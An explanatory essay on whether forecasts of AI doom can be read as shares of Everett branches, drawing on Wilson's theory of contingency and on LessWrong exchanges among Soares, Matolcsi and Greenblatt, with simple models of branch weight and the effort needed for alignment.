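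In effect, this moves the branch point back until the unknown fact varies between branches. It works for many empirical facts, but most of the added branches do not descend from the present, so nothing we do can affect them. People in a branch that split off centuries ago might flourish even if every branch in our own future is doomed.

Moving the branch point doesn't help at all with logical facts. *Study Sequence 6* accepts this and says that uncertainty about whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 is not about timelines. It also distinguishes uncertainty about timelines from uncertainty about vague concepts and about the basic nature of reality. A forecast of doom can involve all of these. Whether a training method produces deceptive models may be largely a matter of logic, and what would count as a permanent loss of control is not always clear.

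### Wilson's case for branches as possibilities

In *The Nature of Contingency* (2020), the philosopher Alastair Wilson argues for a much deeper connection between possibility and branches, in which the possible worlds are the branches. David Lewis, who formulated the Principal Principle, also believed that every possible world is as real as ours. On his view, when we call our world "actual", we are only saying which one we are in, much as "here" picks out a place. Few philosophers accepted his arguments for so many extra worlds. Wilson instead gets his worlds from quantum mechanics, by assuming that Everett was right about it.

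On Wilson's view, something is contingent if it is true in some branches and false in others, and necessary if it is true in all of them. The objective chance of an event is the weight of the branches in which it happens. Wilson also holds that two branches that "split" today were separate all along, with exactly matching histories until now. A person is therefore in just one branch from the start, and can sensibly wonder what will happen in it.

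Wilson links these chances to belief with an Everettian version of the Principal Principle. According to one review of *The Nature of Contingency*, a rational person considers the worlds that match her own up to the present, and her credence in a proposition equals the proportion of those worlds in which it is true. This principle appears to make the probability of doom a fraction of worlds.

But these worlds must match her own in every respect up to now, even those she knows nothing about, such as whether an intruder tampered with a company's training data last month. She can't tell which set of worlds to take the proportion from, so she has to average over the possible sets, as with the sealed quantum device.

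Multiverses' *Taking Chance Seriously*, an interview with Wilson, discusses whether a claim such as "either candidate could win" only expresses doubt or describes an objective feature of the world. Wilson's theory gives such claims an objective meaning, which makes them easier to get wrong. If conditions today doom humanity in every future branch, then "we could still survive" is false in Wilson's sense, even if it is reasonable to say. "The Exponential Time Hypothesis could be true", however, only expresses doubt.

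Even if Wilson is right, branches can't represent every kind of uncertainty. Le Bihan, in a review of *The Nature of Contingency*, finds the theory a powerful explanation of possibility, but points out that Wilson must deny that the multiverse could have failed to exist. The other review discusses universes with different fundamental laws, which seem possible but are not among the branches. A forecaster can also doubt that many worlds is true, and that doubt can't be a share of branches because there is no branch in which the theory is false. So Wilson's worlds can account for objective chances, but a forecaster still needs epistemic probabilities.

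### Does a 99 percent chance of doom guarantee survivors?

The LessWrong discussion of the idiom turned into an argument about AI. One participant complained that people on the site treat possible futures as if they were Everett branches. He wrote that it was entirely possible that AI would kill everyone in every branch descending from the present. Someone replied that this would require a probability of exactly 100 percent, and that a 99 percent chance of annihilation would mean "a guaranteed 1% of worlds with survivors".

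The critic cited this reply as an example of the mistake. The reply assumes that all our uncertainty is about which future branch we will find ourselves in, and leaves out uncertainty about processes already under way that will turn out the same in every branch. In the critic's view, there was some chance that humanity dies in every future branch, some chance that it survives in every one, and some chance that the outcome depends on the branch.

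He illustrated this with a computer program that runs for ten minutes and should return 63, but returns 62 because the programmer made a mistake. During those ten minutes the computer and its user split into an enormous number of branches, and the program returns 62 in all of them. Someone who had not checked the code might have thought 63 was likely, even though no branch would produce it. The critic allowed for exceptions, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and small differences in timing can change the result of some programs. But engineers notice and replace unreliable machines, and they build computers for use in space to withstand radiation. People can therefore make a process come out the same way across branches, and the critic saw no reason to rule out that AI development is already such a process.

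A third participant, who knew the physics well, thought that the critic had underestimated how much it takes for something to happen in *no* branch. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given physical register with probability $10^{-12}$. Suppose also that the calculation fails only if 20 protected registers go wrong together, and that each of these goes wrong only if 10 physical registers flip. The probability of failure is then

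$$\left(10^{-12}\right)^{10 \times 20} = 10^{-2400}.$$

At $10^{22}$ operations per second, roughly his figure for all the world's computers, we would expect to see one such failure every $10^{2370}$ years, even though the branches where it happens exist.

Unlike computers, the Earth wasn't designed to be predictable. The defender listed several ways humanity might escape: a last-minute solution to alignment, global coordination, luck in the chaotic process that gives an AI its motives, or a collapse of civilization before anyone builds the AI. Most of these would be possible even if every AI of a certain kind were necessarily hostile, since people wouldn't have to build one. He concluded that some surviving branches almost certainly exist, but said it was more of an open question whether they resemble ordinary changes in the weather or a freak coincidence of cosmic rays.

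### Three claims about surviving branches

The two sides were closer than they sounded, because they were defending and attacking different claims:

1. Some surviving branch exists: $w > 0$.
2. Survivors have appreciable weight: $w$ is at least, say, 0.01.
3. The survivors' weight equals the forecaster's credence in survival: $w = s$.

The defender argued for the first claim, and he was very probably right if the many-worlds interpretation is true. The critic meant to attack the third claim, but his example denied the first, and he later admitted that it was a poor example. The defender agreed that people should not confuse branches with possible futures, and said that most of his uncertainty about AI was about which model of the world was correct, not about quantum events. Neither settled the second claim.

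A forecaster who is 99 percent sure of doom need not accept all three claims. If she is certain that $w$ is 0.01, all three are true. But she might instead have 1 percent credence that nearly every branch survives, and 99 percent credence that survivors have a weight of only $10^{-2400}$. Her credence in survival is still 1 percent, and she is still certain that survivors exist. However, she is 99 percent confident that the second claim is false, and the third is false under both possibilities.

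The critic gave a good reason not to take comfort from the first claim alone. If nearly all branches are doomed, the weight of the surviving branches may be far smaller than the chance that we have misunderstood quantum mechanics. He had hope for humanity because his ability to predict was limited, and he would have had that hope even if there were only one world.

People can move from the first claim to the second in one sentence. In *All of interstice's Comments + Replies*, the commenter interstice suggests that if alignment "isn't completely impossible", the branches where humanity succeeds should have weight at least roughly comparable to those where it fails. The premise supports the first claim at most, while the conclusion is a strong form of the second. To connect them, interstice would need a reason to think that success depends on things that often go differently after the branches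 split. If the outcome is overdetermined, as Soares thinks likely, a forecaster could give survival a 20 percent chance without expecting close to a fifth of the branches to survive.

Here are four typical sentences, each with a version that makes its claim explicit. Where a sentence is ambiguous, the explicit version has only one of the possible meanings.

| Typical sentence | Rewritten | Claim about branches |
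|---|---|---|
| "We survive in 20 percent of worlds." | "My credence that humanity will survive is 20 percent." | None |
| "Even with a 99 percent chance of doom, some worlds make it." | "I am 99 percent sure that we are doomed, and almost certain that at least one branch descending from today has survivors, however little it weighs." | Some surviving branch exists |
| "If alignment is possible at all, plenty of timelines solve it." | "I think it likely that, counting from 2020, humanity solves alignment and survives in at least 10 percent of the branch weight." | Survivors have appreciable weight |
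| "AI kills everyone in half of all timelines." | "I am sure that, counting from today, half of the branch weight is doomed, so my credence in doom is one half." | Survivors' weight equals credence in survival |

If the speaker of the last sentence is sure of the weight, she must also think that no research into present conditions could change her forecast.

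## The view that nearly all branches share one outcome

Replying to an essay by Nate Soares, the commenter interstice suggested that branches where humanity solves alignment should weigh about as much as those where it fails. Soares answered that a person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance need not think that 20 percent of the branches starting from the present succeed. He guessed, in a line Matolcsi quotes, that "whether we win or lose from the current board position is grossly overdetermined". He added that people are uncertain which way it is overdetermined, and that this is what they are fighting for.

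He compared this to the speed of light. We should probably give odds of more than one in a billion that something can break the light-speed limit, but nobody concludes that one photon in every billion breaks it. The laws of physics either allow it or don't, and they are the same for all photons.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares gave a fuller example. Suppose someone is 50/50 on whether humanity is up to the task of solving alignment, because she can't tell which of two hypotheses is true. One is that alignment is easy enough, as a matter of computer science, for civilization to "bumble its way" to a solution. The other is that civilization is nowhere near good enough. Her 50 percent comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. If the first hypothesis is true, nearly all branches survive, and if the second is true, nearly all are doomed. (The even odds were only an illustration.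 According to Matolcsi, Soares is known for telling people that AI will kill their children with a probability above 90 percent.)

### The argument from fixed difficulty

Soares made his case in scattered comments. Put together, they amount to something like this:

1. The difficulty of aligning a powerful AI is a fact about mathematics and about how training works, so it is the same in every branch.
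2. How well a society responds to the problem depends mostly on stable features of its institutions and culture, which are much the same in all branches from a recent branch point.
3. Physical accidents after the branch point rarely change the response by enough to close the gap between what a society does and what the problem requires.
4. So nearly all branches have the same outcome, and $w$ is close to 0 or close to 1.

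Soares's argument covers social facts as well as technical ones. He wrote that we are still unsure how sensitive the population is to argument, and how sensibly governments respond if the population shifts, but he thinks the outcome is probably overdetermined. For example, the month in which voters become alarmed about AI may vary between branches, and so may the names of the ministers. But if governments of our kind nearly always respond to such alarm with symbolic measures, they will do so in nearly every branch. If an analyst doesn't know how such governments respond, most of her political uncertainty is empirical uncertainty about something already settled.

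Soares measures the distance between doom and survival in quantum bits. Each bit is a quantum event with two equally weighted results. If a doomed civilization would survive only if 75 such events all went a particular way, the surviving branches would have a weight of

$$w = 2^{-75} \approx 3 \times 10^{-23}.$$

If several combinations of events could each produce the same outcome, their weights add up. Soares said it wouldn't be shocking if one outcome outweighed the other by a factor of around $2^{75}$. That would only mean that we had not been "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm away" from the other outcome.

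### The limits Soares put on the claim

When Matolcsi and others pressed him, Soares explained that he had picked 75 bits because it is roughly the point at which survivors could no longer buy even one star for the doomed branches, not as an estimate of how doomed anyone is. He also clarified that if a population doesn't come close to solving alignment, making those same people succeed by adjusting the background particles around them would mean adjusting a great many. He denied saying that hardly any possible human population could solve it.

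The claim also depends heavily on the branch point. Soares imagined people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them. Almost none of the branches from that moment contain survivors. But he thought it very likely that 75 bits would be enough to save a doomed Earth if someone could choose them fifty years earlier, since that is long enough to change who is born. He guessed that the points of no return lie weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades.

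When he was writing in 2024, Soares's best guess was that a doomed Earth was already more than 75 bits from safety. But he said he hadn't thought about it in detail, that the answer probably varied between the doomed worlds he found plausible, and that a good argument could change his mind. He also agreed that survival still had far more weight than $2^{-75}$ in some worlds he found plausible, and that his choices get their meaning from the worlds where they affect the odds.

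This is much weaker than "grossly overdetermined" sounds. Soares's distribution over $w$ has most of its probability near the two ends, but some in the middle. He is also much more confident that a credence differs from a branch weight than he is about how small the smaller weight would be.

### Two nuclear calculations

Physics can determine the answer to a dangerous question long before anyone works it out. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes two examples involving nuclear weapons. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only one, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. The other, lithium-7, turned into tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, far faster than they expected. The fallout caused deaths and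 exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not.

The designers of Castle Bravo were confident that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but its lithium-7 reacted in every branch where they fired it, so no large share of branches had that yield. Similarly, if a physicist had given the atmosphere a 1 percent chance of igniting before anyone did the calculation, that would not have meant that it was about to burn in 1 percent of branches. Soares thinks about alignment in the same way, as a calculation that already has an answer even though we haven't finished it.

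However, people's choices could change the outcome in only one of these two cases. A thermonuclear explosion can't ignite the atmosphere, so humanity would have survived the tests even if the physicists had made a mistake in 1946. Lithium-7 was dangerous in every branch, but in some branches someone may have measured the reaction in time and warned the designers. Similarly, if alignment is very hard, people could still find out and decide not to build the AI, so $w$ will be near 0 only if people in nearly every branch build it anyway.

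Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that people are so predictable. He writes that a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange on at least two occasions, and names Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. The physics of the weapons was the same in every branch, but the outcome may have depended on who was on duty. This is only moderate evidence against Soares, because other officers might have made the same choice, and nobody can observe the branches where they were on duty.

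Nielsen also rejects the idea that technology develops along a nearly inevitable path. There are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, and which ones they do invent depends on their ideas and institutions. If that is right, the difficulty of alignment depends on which kind of AI people build, which is partly an accident of history. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes becoming less worried over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. A different route to powerful AI might have been safer or more dangerous. The route could easily vary between branches that diverged in 1990, but it probably varies much less between branches diverging today, because the leading companies have already built their businesses on language models.

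### Why fixed difficulty does not fix the outcome

Suppose alignment is equally difficult in every branch. People in different branches could still make different amounts of progress before the deadline, which is when someone builds an AI too powerful to control. If the deadline falls near the date when a typical branch would finish the work, some branches will finish in time and others will not.

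A simple model shows when this matters. Let $D$ be the amount of useful work, in person-years, that it takes to solve alignment. Let $M$ be the amount that people do before the deadline in a typical branch, so that half of the branch weight gets more than $M$ and half gets less. Humanity survives if it does at least $D$. One convenient curve for the survival weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (D/M)^a}.$$

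The larger $a$ is, the more alike the branches are. If $a$ is 3, luck matters a fair amount, and the middle half of branches by weight do between 0.7 and 1.4 times the typical amount of work. If $a$ is 30, the middle half are within about 4 percent of the typical amount.

| Work needed, compared with work done in a typical branch | $w$ if $a = 3$ | $w$ if $a = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.999 | $1 - 10^{-30}$ |
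| Half | 0.89 | $1 - 10^{-9}$ |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.11 | $10^{-9}$ |
| Ten times | 0.001 | $10^{-30}$ |

In the first and last rows, luck hardly matters and Soares is right. In the middle row, the difficulty is just as fixed, but half of the branch weight survives, so someone who knew the exact difficulty of alignment would still have to put the chance of doom at 50 percent.

The dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* uses a similar curve to explain why good advice can't save some projects. A security expert is asked to advise a company with a careless leader, and puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might make success five times as likely, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to 1, so the chance of success would still be practically zero. If a project had a 15 percent chance of success, looking for ways to reach 30 or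 80 percent could make sense. In the model above, the odds of doom against survival are $(D/M)^a$. With $a = 3$, doubling the work done in every branch multiplies the odds of survival by eight. This raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.89 if the odds start out even, but only from 0.000001 to 0.000008 if they start at a million to one against survival.

Reaching the numbers Soares mentions also takes an enormous shortfall, unless $a$ is large. With $a = 3$, $w$ falls to $2^{-75}$ only if the work needed is about 34 million times the work done. With $a = 30$, six times is enough. So anyone who thinks the survivors of a failed Earth weigh less than $2^{-75}$ must believe either that we are extremely far from solving alignment or that chance barely affects how much people get done.

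### How wide the spread of difficulty must be

A forecaster doesn't know $D$, so she has to spread her credence over a range of difficulties. She can be nearly certain that $w$ is extreme only if most of that credence falls well away from the middle of the curve.

People often discuss the range using a scale from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives rough estimates of the effort involved for part of the scale, most of them produced with the help of AI models. By these estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to and including Apollo took about 3.5 million, roughly 160 times as much. Work on AI safety and alignment has so far taken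 between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years.

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is somewhere between steam-engine safety and Apollo, with her credence spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that a typical branch will do an amount of work in the middle of that range, about 270,000 person-years. Call $w$ middling if it is between 0.01 and 0.99. On the curve, middling values cover about $4/a$ powers of ten in difficulty. If her credence covers $L$ powers of ten, the share of it in the middling region is therefore about

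$$\frac{4}{aL}.$$

$L$ is about 2.2. With $a = 3$, 60 percent of her credence is on middling values of $w$, so Soares's view is false for her. To reduce that to 10 percent, she would have to either spread her credence over 13 powers of ten, which is absurd, or believe that $a$ is at least 18, in which case the amount of useful work varies by only about 6 percent either way across the middle half of the branch weight.

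She could also reach Soares's view if her distribution had a gap in the middle. Suppose she thinks alignment is either exactly as hard as steam-engine safety or exactly as hard as Apollo. Then, even with $a = 3$, $w$ is either about 0.9995 or about 0.0005. Soares's example has such a gap, since civilization either bumbles through or is nowhere near up to the task. For a gap to produce his view when $a = 3$, the easiest of the hard cases must be at least about 20 times as hard as the hardest of the easy ones, and the work people will actually do must fall between them.

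One reason to expect a gap comes from the far end of Olah's scale. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, far less than the work on Apollo. The problem is hard because it seems to require a new idea, and money can't reliably buy one. If aligning a superintelligence is like that, and most present work won't carry over to it, doubling that work would hardly help. This only partly supports the low end of Soares's view, because when progress depends on a rare insight by one of a handful of people, the date of the insight may vary a lot between branches.

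The same post's conclusion points the other way. Its author thinks that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, guesses that researchers are 10 to 20 percent done, and doubts that they will finish in time at the present rate. The author recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and trying to gain more time. That advice makes most sense if $D$ and $M$ are fairly close, because effort and luck then decide the outcome.

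Present evidence doesn't rule out either picture. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment would be at the trivial or steam-engine end of the scale if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thought an Apollo-sized problem was still very possible, because developers had not yet really had to oversee systems whose work people can't check, or to train AIs heavily on long-running tasks, such as managing a company, where gaining resources and power helps. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, saying that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. If success on the easy problems is about equally likely whether the later ones are easy or hard, it is weak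 evidence about which we face.

Uncertainty about social facts helps Soares here. The outcome depends on the ratio of $D$ to $M$, so not knowing $M$ spreads a forecaster's credence just as much as not knowing $D$. $M$ could be very uncertain. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that AIs of nearly genius level, if people could trust them, might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years. Whether AIs can do that may be largely a technical fact, the same in every branch. A forecaster unsure of it could reasonably spread her credence over several more powers of ten, which would put more of it at the ends of the curve.

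The curve still leaves out some ways for humanity to live or die. People could fail even if alignment is easy. Hubinger calls that possible and "particularly embarrassing", though he doesn't expect it. And people could survive even if alignment is impossible, if a war, an economic collapse or a treaty stops them from building the AI. Suppose that, with these possibilities included, $w$ is 0.95 in the easy case and 0.05 in the hard case. A forecaster who gives the two cases even odds then has a branch correlation of 0.81, so most of her uncertainty is still about facts that are already settled. But in the hard case one branch in twenty, by weight, survives. For that weight to be as low as $2^{-75}$, every route to survival, including those unrelated to solving alignment, must be that rare.

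## The view that survival and doom both carry real weight

In his exchange with Soares, David Matolcsi argued that many things besides the facts of computer science affect whether people solve alignment. He found it hard to believe that all of them together would save no more than a $2^{-75}$ share of the branches. As an illustration rather than a prediction, he described a future in which someone attacks Taiwan with nuclear weapons and chip development halts. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalizes the experiments, which succeed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sided with Matolcsi.

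$2^{-75}$ is about 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$. If a route to survival needs eleven separate pieces of luck, each with a chance of 1 in 100, its weight is $10^{-22}$, which is nearly four times as large. So even a far-fetched route can have enough weight, provided that humanity survives at the end of it.

### What varies between branches

History is as contingent as Matolcsi thought only if quantum events change large events, such as wars and elections, and those events change whether humanity survives.

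Physicists have estimated how small random events grow into large ones in some cases. Albrecht and Phillips estimate in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) that quantum noise in the fluid around nerve cells shifts the timing of a coin toss by about a millisecond, enough to change how the coin lands. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues found in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) that, in a simplified model of turbulence, the random motion of molecules makes even the largest eddies unpredictable within a few turnovers, or about a quarter of an hour for an eddy a kilometre across.

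Over decades, noise like this changes who exists. Around 100 million genetically different sperm compete at each conception, and a small change in timing is enough for a different one to reach the egg. Over a few years the effects are harder to judge, because mostly the same people are still in charge.

Thomas Kwa and Oliver Habryka disagreed about a case of this kind in *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election*, a question on LessWrong. The case involves a forecaster who knows everything about the present but not how future quantum events will turn out. Kwa thought she could not be more than 99.9 percent sure who will win a US presidential election four years away, because chaotic systems would quickly magnify the quantum noise. Habryka thought she could, because the world has far more large-scale patterns than people notice, and many of them would survive the noise.

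One commenter considered the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida. Bush got about three quarters of the 71,000 votes in Florida's Okaloosa County, which had no significant rain that day. Using research on rain and turnout, the commenter calculated that a two-inch downpour there would have cost Bush a net 634 votes, enough to give Florida and the presidency to Al Gore. Only one of the 140 November days the commenter checked was that wet, and only one of the 59 elections so far was that close. Multiplying those two rates gives about 1 in 8,000, so to get above 0.1 percent the commenter also had to count the many other storms and close states that could have changed a result.

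Others pointed out that a 75-year-old candidate has a more than 10 percent chance of dying within four years, and that some of those deaths depend on chance. Someone else quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who noted that the chance of Hitler, Stalin and Mao all being born boys was only 1 in 8.

A commenter on Habryka's side compared a voter's brain to a team of builders. If someone nudges a plank in the pile, the builders still put it where it belongs or use another plank that does the same job. Similarly, a voter's opinions rest on years of experience, so a little noise doesn't change them. The commenter also thought small accidents could have changed whole campaigns of the Second World War but not who won it, because the winning side had enormous material advantages.

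Kwa probably has the stronger argument about elections, since 0.1 percent is a low bar and some elections are very close. But the war example shows how Soares could accept this and still disagree about AI. A different president or a ten-year chip shortage might change when the dangerous AI arrives and who builds it, but humanity might still lose control of it. Soares doubts that a few lucky accidents would enable a population nowhere near solving alignment to solve it.

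Suppose that in 5 percent of branches by weight, a war in the next five years stops the supply of advanced chips for a decade, and that in one in ten of those branches, people use the time to solve alignment or agree never to build the AI. This route alone then makes $w$ at least 0.5 percent. To get $w$ down to $2^{-75}$, Soares would have to think that people use the time well in only one in $2 \times 10^{21}$ of the branches with a war. It is hard to see what evidence about human behaviour could justify that much confidence.

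### The argument from Soares's career

Matolcsi also thought that Soares's choice of career was inconsistent with such extreme numbers. Quantum events helped determine that Soares was born rather than a less able sibling, so some of the branches that split 50 years ago contain him and others don't. If all the quantum events of those 50 years change the chance of survival by at most $2^{-75}$, then neither Soares's existence nor anyone else's life's work can change it by more than that. Matolcsi concluded that anyone who believed this should give up on AI safety and fund malaria bed nets instead, because the healthy years they save are fairly easy to calculate.

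The argument treats conception as a kind of randomized trial. Let $p$ be the share of the branch weight in which someone does a certain piece of work. Let $\Delta$ be the difference the work makes, meaning the survival rate in the branches with the work minus the rate in those without it. Then at least a fraction $\Delta$ of the branches with the work must survive, and at least a fraction $\Delta$ of the branches without it must be doomed. This gives

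$$w \ge p\,\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-w \ge (1-p)\,\Delta .$$

If $p$ is one half, and either survival or doom has a weight of only $2^{-75}$, then $\Delta$ is at most $2^{-74}$. People as useful as Soares may exist in far fewer than half of all branches, but $\Delta$ would still be tiny. If only one branch in a million had anyone like him, and survival had a weight of $2^{-75}$, his work could make a difference of at most about 1 in $4 \times 10^{16}$.

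Whether bed nets are then the better cause depends on how many future people one counts. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, lowering the risk of extinction by $2^{-75}$ saves $2 \times 10^{-13}$ lives on average. It is as good as saving one person for certain only if about $4 \times 10^{22}$ lives are at stake. Some people expect the future to hold that many. Matolcsi allowed that the stakes might make up for probabilities of roughly this size, but he thought fighting malaria would be the better choice if Soares had picked $2^{-100}$.

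### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt reasoned in the other direction, from how much Soares must think his work matters to what this implied about the branches.

Greenblatt guessed that Soares was 35, and supposed that the probability of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. This figure is modest, about what each person alive would get if humanity were certain to be saved and everyone deserved equal credit. Greenblatt thought a much smaller number would be surprising, and might mean that Soares should be doing something else. One quantum bit 35 years ago could have decided whether someone as good as Soares was born, so one bit can change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion.

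Greenblatt then considered branches that split only ten years ago, when Soares was already an adult. A few more bits, perhaps ten, could change the weather or which children are born, and through them whether Soares gets ill and loses a week of work. If his contribution is spread over 20 years, one week is worth

$$\frac{1}{20 \times 52} \times 10^{-10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Greenblatt added that there must be more efficient ways to use the bits.

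Both effects are far larger than $2^{-75}$. A particular run of ten bits comes up in only one branch in 1,024, so we have to multiply each effect by that share to get a branch weight, as in the inequality for $w$ above.

| Chance event | Bits | Effect on the risk | Smallest survival weight it implies | Compared with $2^{-75}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher like Soares is born | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 2 trillion times as large |
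| That researcher works one more week | 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | $10^{-16}$ | 4 million times as large |

Greenblatt called his argument "a bit messy". The 1 in 10 billion figure is an average over logical facts that would make Soares very helpful and others that would make him useless. But logical facts are the same in every branch, so the average may not describe the actual branches. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that alignment is at exactly the difficulty where Soares lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, and that otherwise he makes no difference. The average effect is then 1 in 10 billion, but there is a 99.9999 percent chance that his birth changes nothing, and in that case $w$ could easily be below $2^{-75}$.

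Greenblatt wasn't sure how to fix this, though he thought the argument was roughly right. It refutes anyone who is certain that $w$ is below $2^{-75}$ and still thinks that AI safety work has a modest chance of helping, but not someone who thinks $w$ is only likely to be that small, which is closer to what Soares believed. Greenblatt was also "super unconfident" about how much difference a quantum bit makes. He admitted that if only one branch in 10 billion survived, the survivors would have little to offer in a trade.

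### Soares's replies

Soares replied to Matolcsi, "What does degree of determination have to do with it?" He asked whether someone who lived in a fully deterministic universe, and didn't know if it would survive, would give up just because the answer was already fixed.

Even if an outcome is already fixed, human decisions can be part of what fixes it, and a person who doesn't know the outcome can't use it as a reason to do nothing. When two chess programs with no random element play each other, the result is fixed before the first move. But if one of them wins, it wins because it searches for good moves, and a copy without the search would lose.

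This is a good answer to a fatalist, but Matolcsi's objection was about how large an effect Soares could have.

Soares had a better reply, which was that he was thinking more of years than of decades, and that decades are long enough to "reroll the population dice". But this gives up the premise that Matolcsi was attacking. If 50 years of noise can turn a doomed population into a capable one, then both that noise and a person's life's work can change the chance of survival by far more than $2^{-75}$.

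Matolcsi then tried to extend the argument to the recent past. He estimated at least a 0.1 percent chance per year that someone as important as Soares dies, becomes seriously ill or loses his career to a scandal. Smaller setbacks, such as a few weeks of illness, are much more common. He reasoned that a year from now, a branch at the 90th percentile of luck should therefore have about 0.01 more years of work like Soares's than a typical branch.

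If $w$ is below $2^{-75}$, the luckiest tenth of branches can have a survival rate of at most ten times that, or about $2^{-72}$. So 0.01 years of work is worth at most $2^{-72}$, and a whole year is worth at most 100 times as much, or about $2^{-65}$. (Matolcsi gave the looser limit of $2^{-62}$.)

Another commenter, mattmacdermott, suggested a possible solution for Soares. Perhaps one person's life's work can't make a difference, but the work of many people can. A person could then join in for whatever reasons make voting worthwhile.

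### Noise and decisions

Matolcsi's calculation for a single year assumes that 100 times as much work has at most 100 times the effect. That assumption is reasonable for one researcher in a large field, but it can be badly wrong for a whole field.

On the curve from the previous section with $a = 30$, if people in a typical branch do twice as much work as alignment requires, about 0.9 branches in a billion are doomed. If everyone did 1 percent less work, the figure would rise to 1.3 in a billion, so random variation of that size hardly matters. But if everyone did 75 percent less, all but about one branch in a billion would be doomed. Nearly every branch survives because people decide to do the work.

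Sensitivity to noise is therefore different from sensitivity to decisions. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Discover's *Endless versions of you in endless parallel universes*, stresses that worlds do not branch because someone made a decision. A person with strong reasons for a choice will make the same choice in nearly all the branches that split while she is thinking about it. The two kinds of sensitivity are easy to confuse if one imagines that every choice splits the world into one where a person does the right thing and another where she doesn't.

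People can make a choice that splits the branches evenly. Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, an excerpt from a book by Carroll, describes a phone app that has a laboratory in Switzerland send a photon towards a half-silvered mirror and reports which way it went. A diner who uses the app to pick his pizza topping will order pepperoni in half of the branches and sausage in the other half. If he hates sausage and decides without the app, he will order pepperoni in nearly all of them. Noise in his nerves may make him speak a millisecond earlier or later without changing what he orders.

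Suppose a government has overwhelming reasons to ban a dangerous kind of AI. It does so in all but $2^{-80}$ of the weight of the branches that have split off since last week, and the ban saves humanity. Humanity is doomed in almost none of these branches, but without the ban it would be doomed in all of them. Conversely, a treaty might be enough to save everyone, but governments might sign it in almost none of the branches.

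So a limit on what noise can do also limits what a decision can do, but only if noise often changes the decision. Noise helped determine whether Soares was born, so Matolcsi's limit holds for branches that split before Soares's birth. It doesn't hold for branches that split last week, because Soares is alive and has made the same choices in nearly all of them.

The inequality for $1-w$ gives a limit for each branch point. Assume that nearly everyone survives and doom has a weight of only $2^{-75}$.

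| Branch point | Share of branches without the work | Most that the work can change survival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the researcher's birth | One half | $2^{-74}$ |
| One year ago, when only an accident could stop the researcher | 1 in 1,000 | $2^{-65}$ |
| One year ago, when 1,000 people had committed themselves and the work would fail only if 30 dropped out | About $10^{-33}$ | No limit |

The second row is Matolcsi's argument about illness, which applies to a single irreplaceable researcher. She can firmly decide to do the work, but she can't decide not to fall ill. The third row fits mattmacdermott's suggestion and assumes that each person has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping out, so 30 people almost never all drop out in the same year.

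In reality, a war or a pandemic could stop all 1,000 at once. If that happened in one branch in a million, the work could change the weight of survival by at most $2^{-55}$. So it is hard to believe both that doom has a weight of only $2^{-75}$, counting from a year ago, and that anyone's work since then has mattered much.

The conflict goes away with less extreme numbers. If 1 branch in 10,000 is doomed and 1 in 1,000 lacks the work, the work could still lower the risk by 10 percentage points. A researcher can consistently think that the outcome is the same in 99.99 percent of recent branches and that her field is the reason.

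Soares's own guess was also about worlds where humanity is already doomed. In those worlds, work that people do in nearly every branch can raise survival by no more than about $2^{-75}$, which means the work fails. The case for his career depends on the other worlds he finds plausible.

### How much weight is real weight?

If Greenblatt's figure of 1 in 10 billion holds in every case, not just on average, then $w$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-11}$, counting from 35 years ago. That is far larger than $2^{-75}$ but still close to zero. A forecaster who gives even odds to $w$ being $5 \times 10^{-11}$ or $1 - 5 \times 10^{-11}$ has a branch correlation of 1 to nine decimal places. Showing that both outcomes have appreciable weight requires a more direct estimate of the weights.

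RussellThor, a commenter in the discussion, thought that even if alignment is easy, survival might be 95 percent likely rather than 99.9999 percent, because humanity could first destroy itself with the help of weaker AI. RussellThor guessed that the truth was closer to 50/50 than to either extreme.

Greenblatt expected that more than 0.1 percent of all civilizations that look about as competent as ours would stay in control of their future, even if AI takes over here and alignment turns out to be unusually hard. That group is much broader than the branches descending from a recent date, so his estimate doesn't give us $w$. Soares replied that there was a decent chance that the failures are "hypercorrelated", because the problem may be solvable by a far more capable civilization but much too hard for any civilization like ours.

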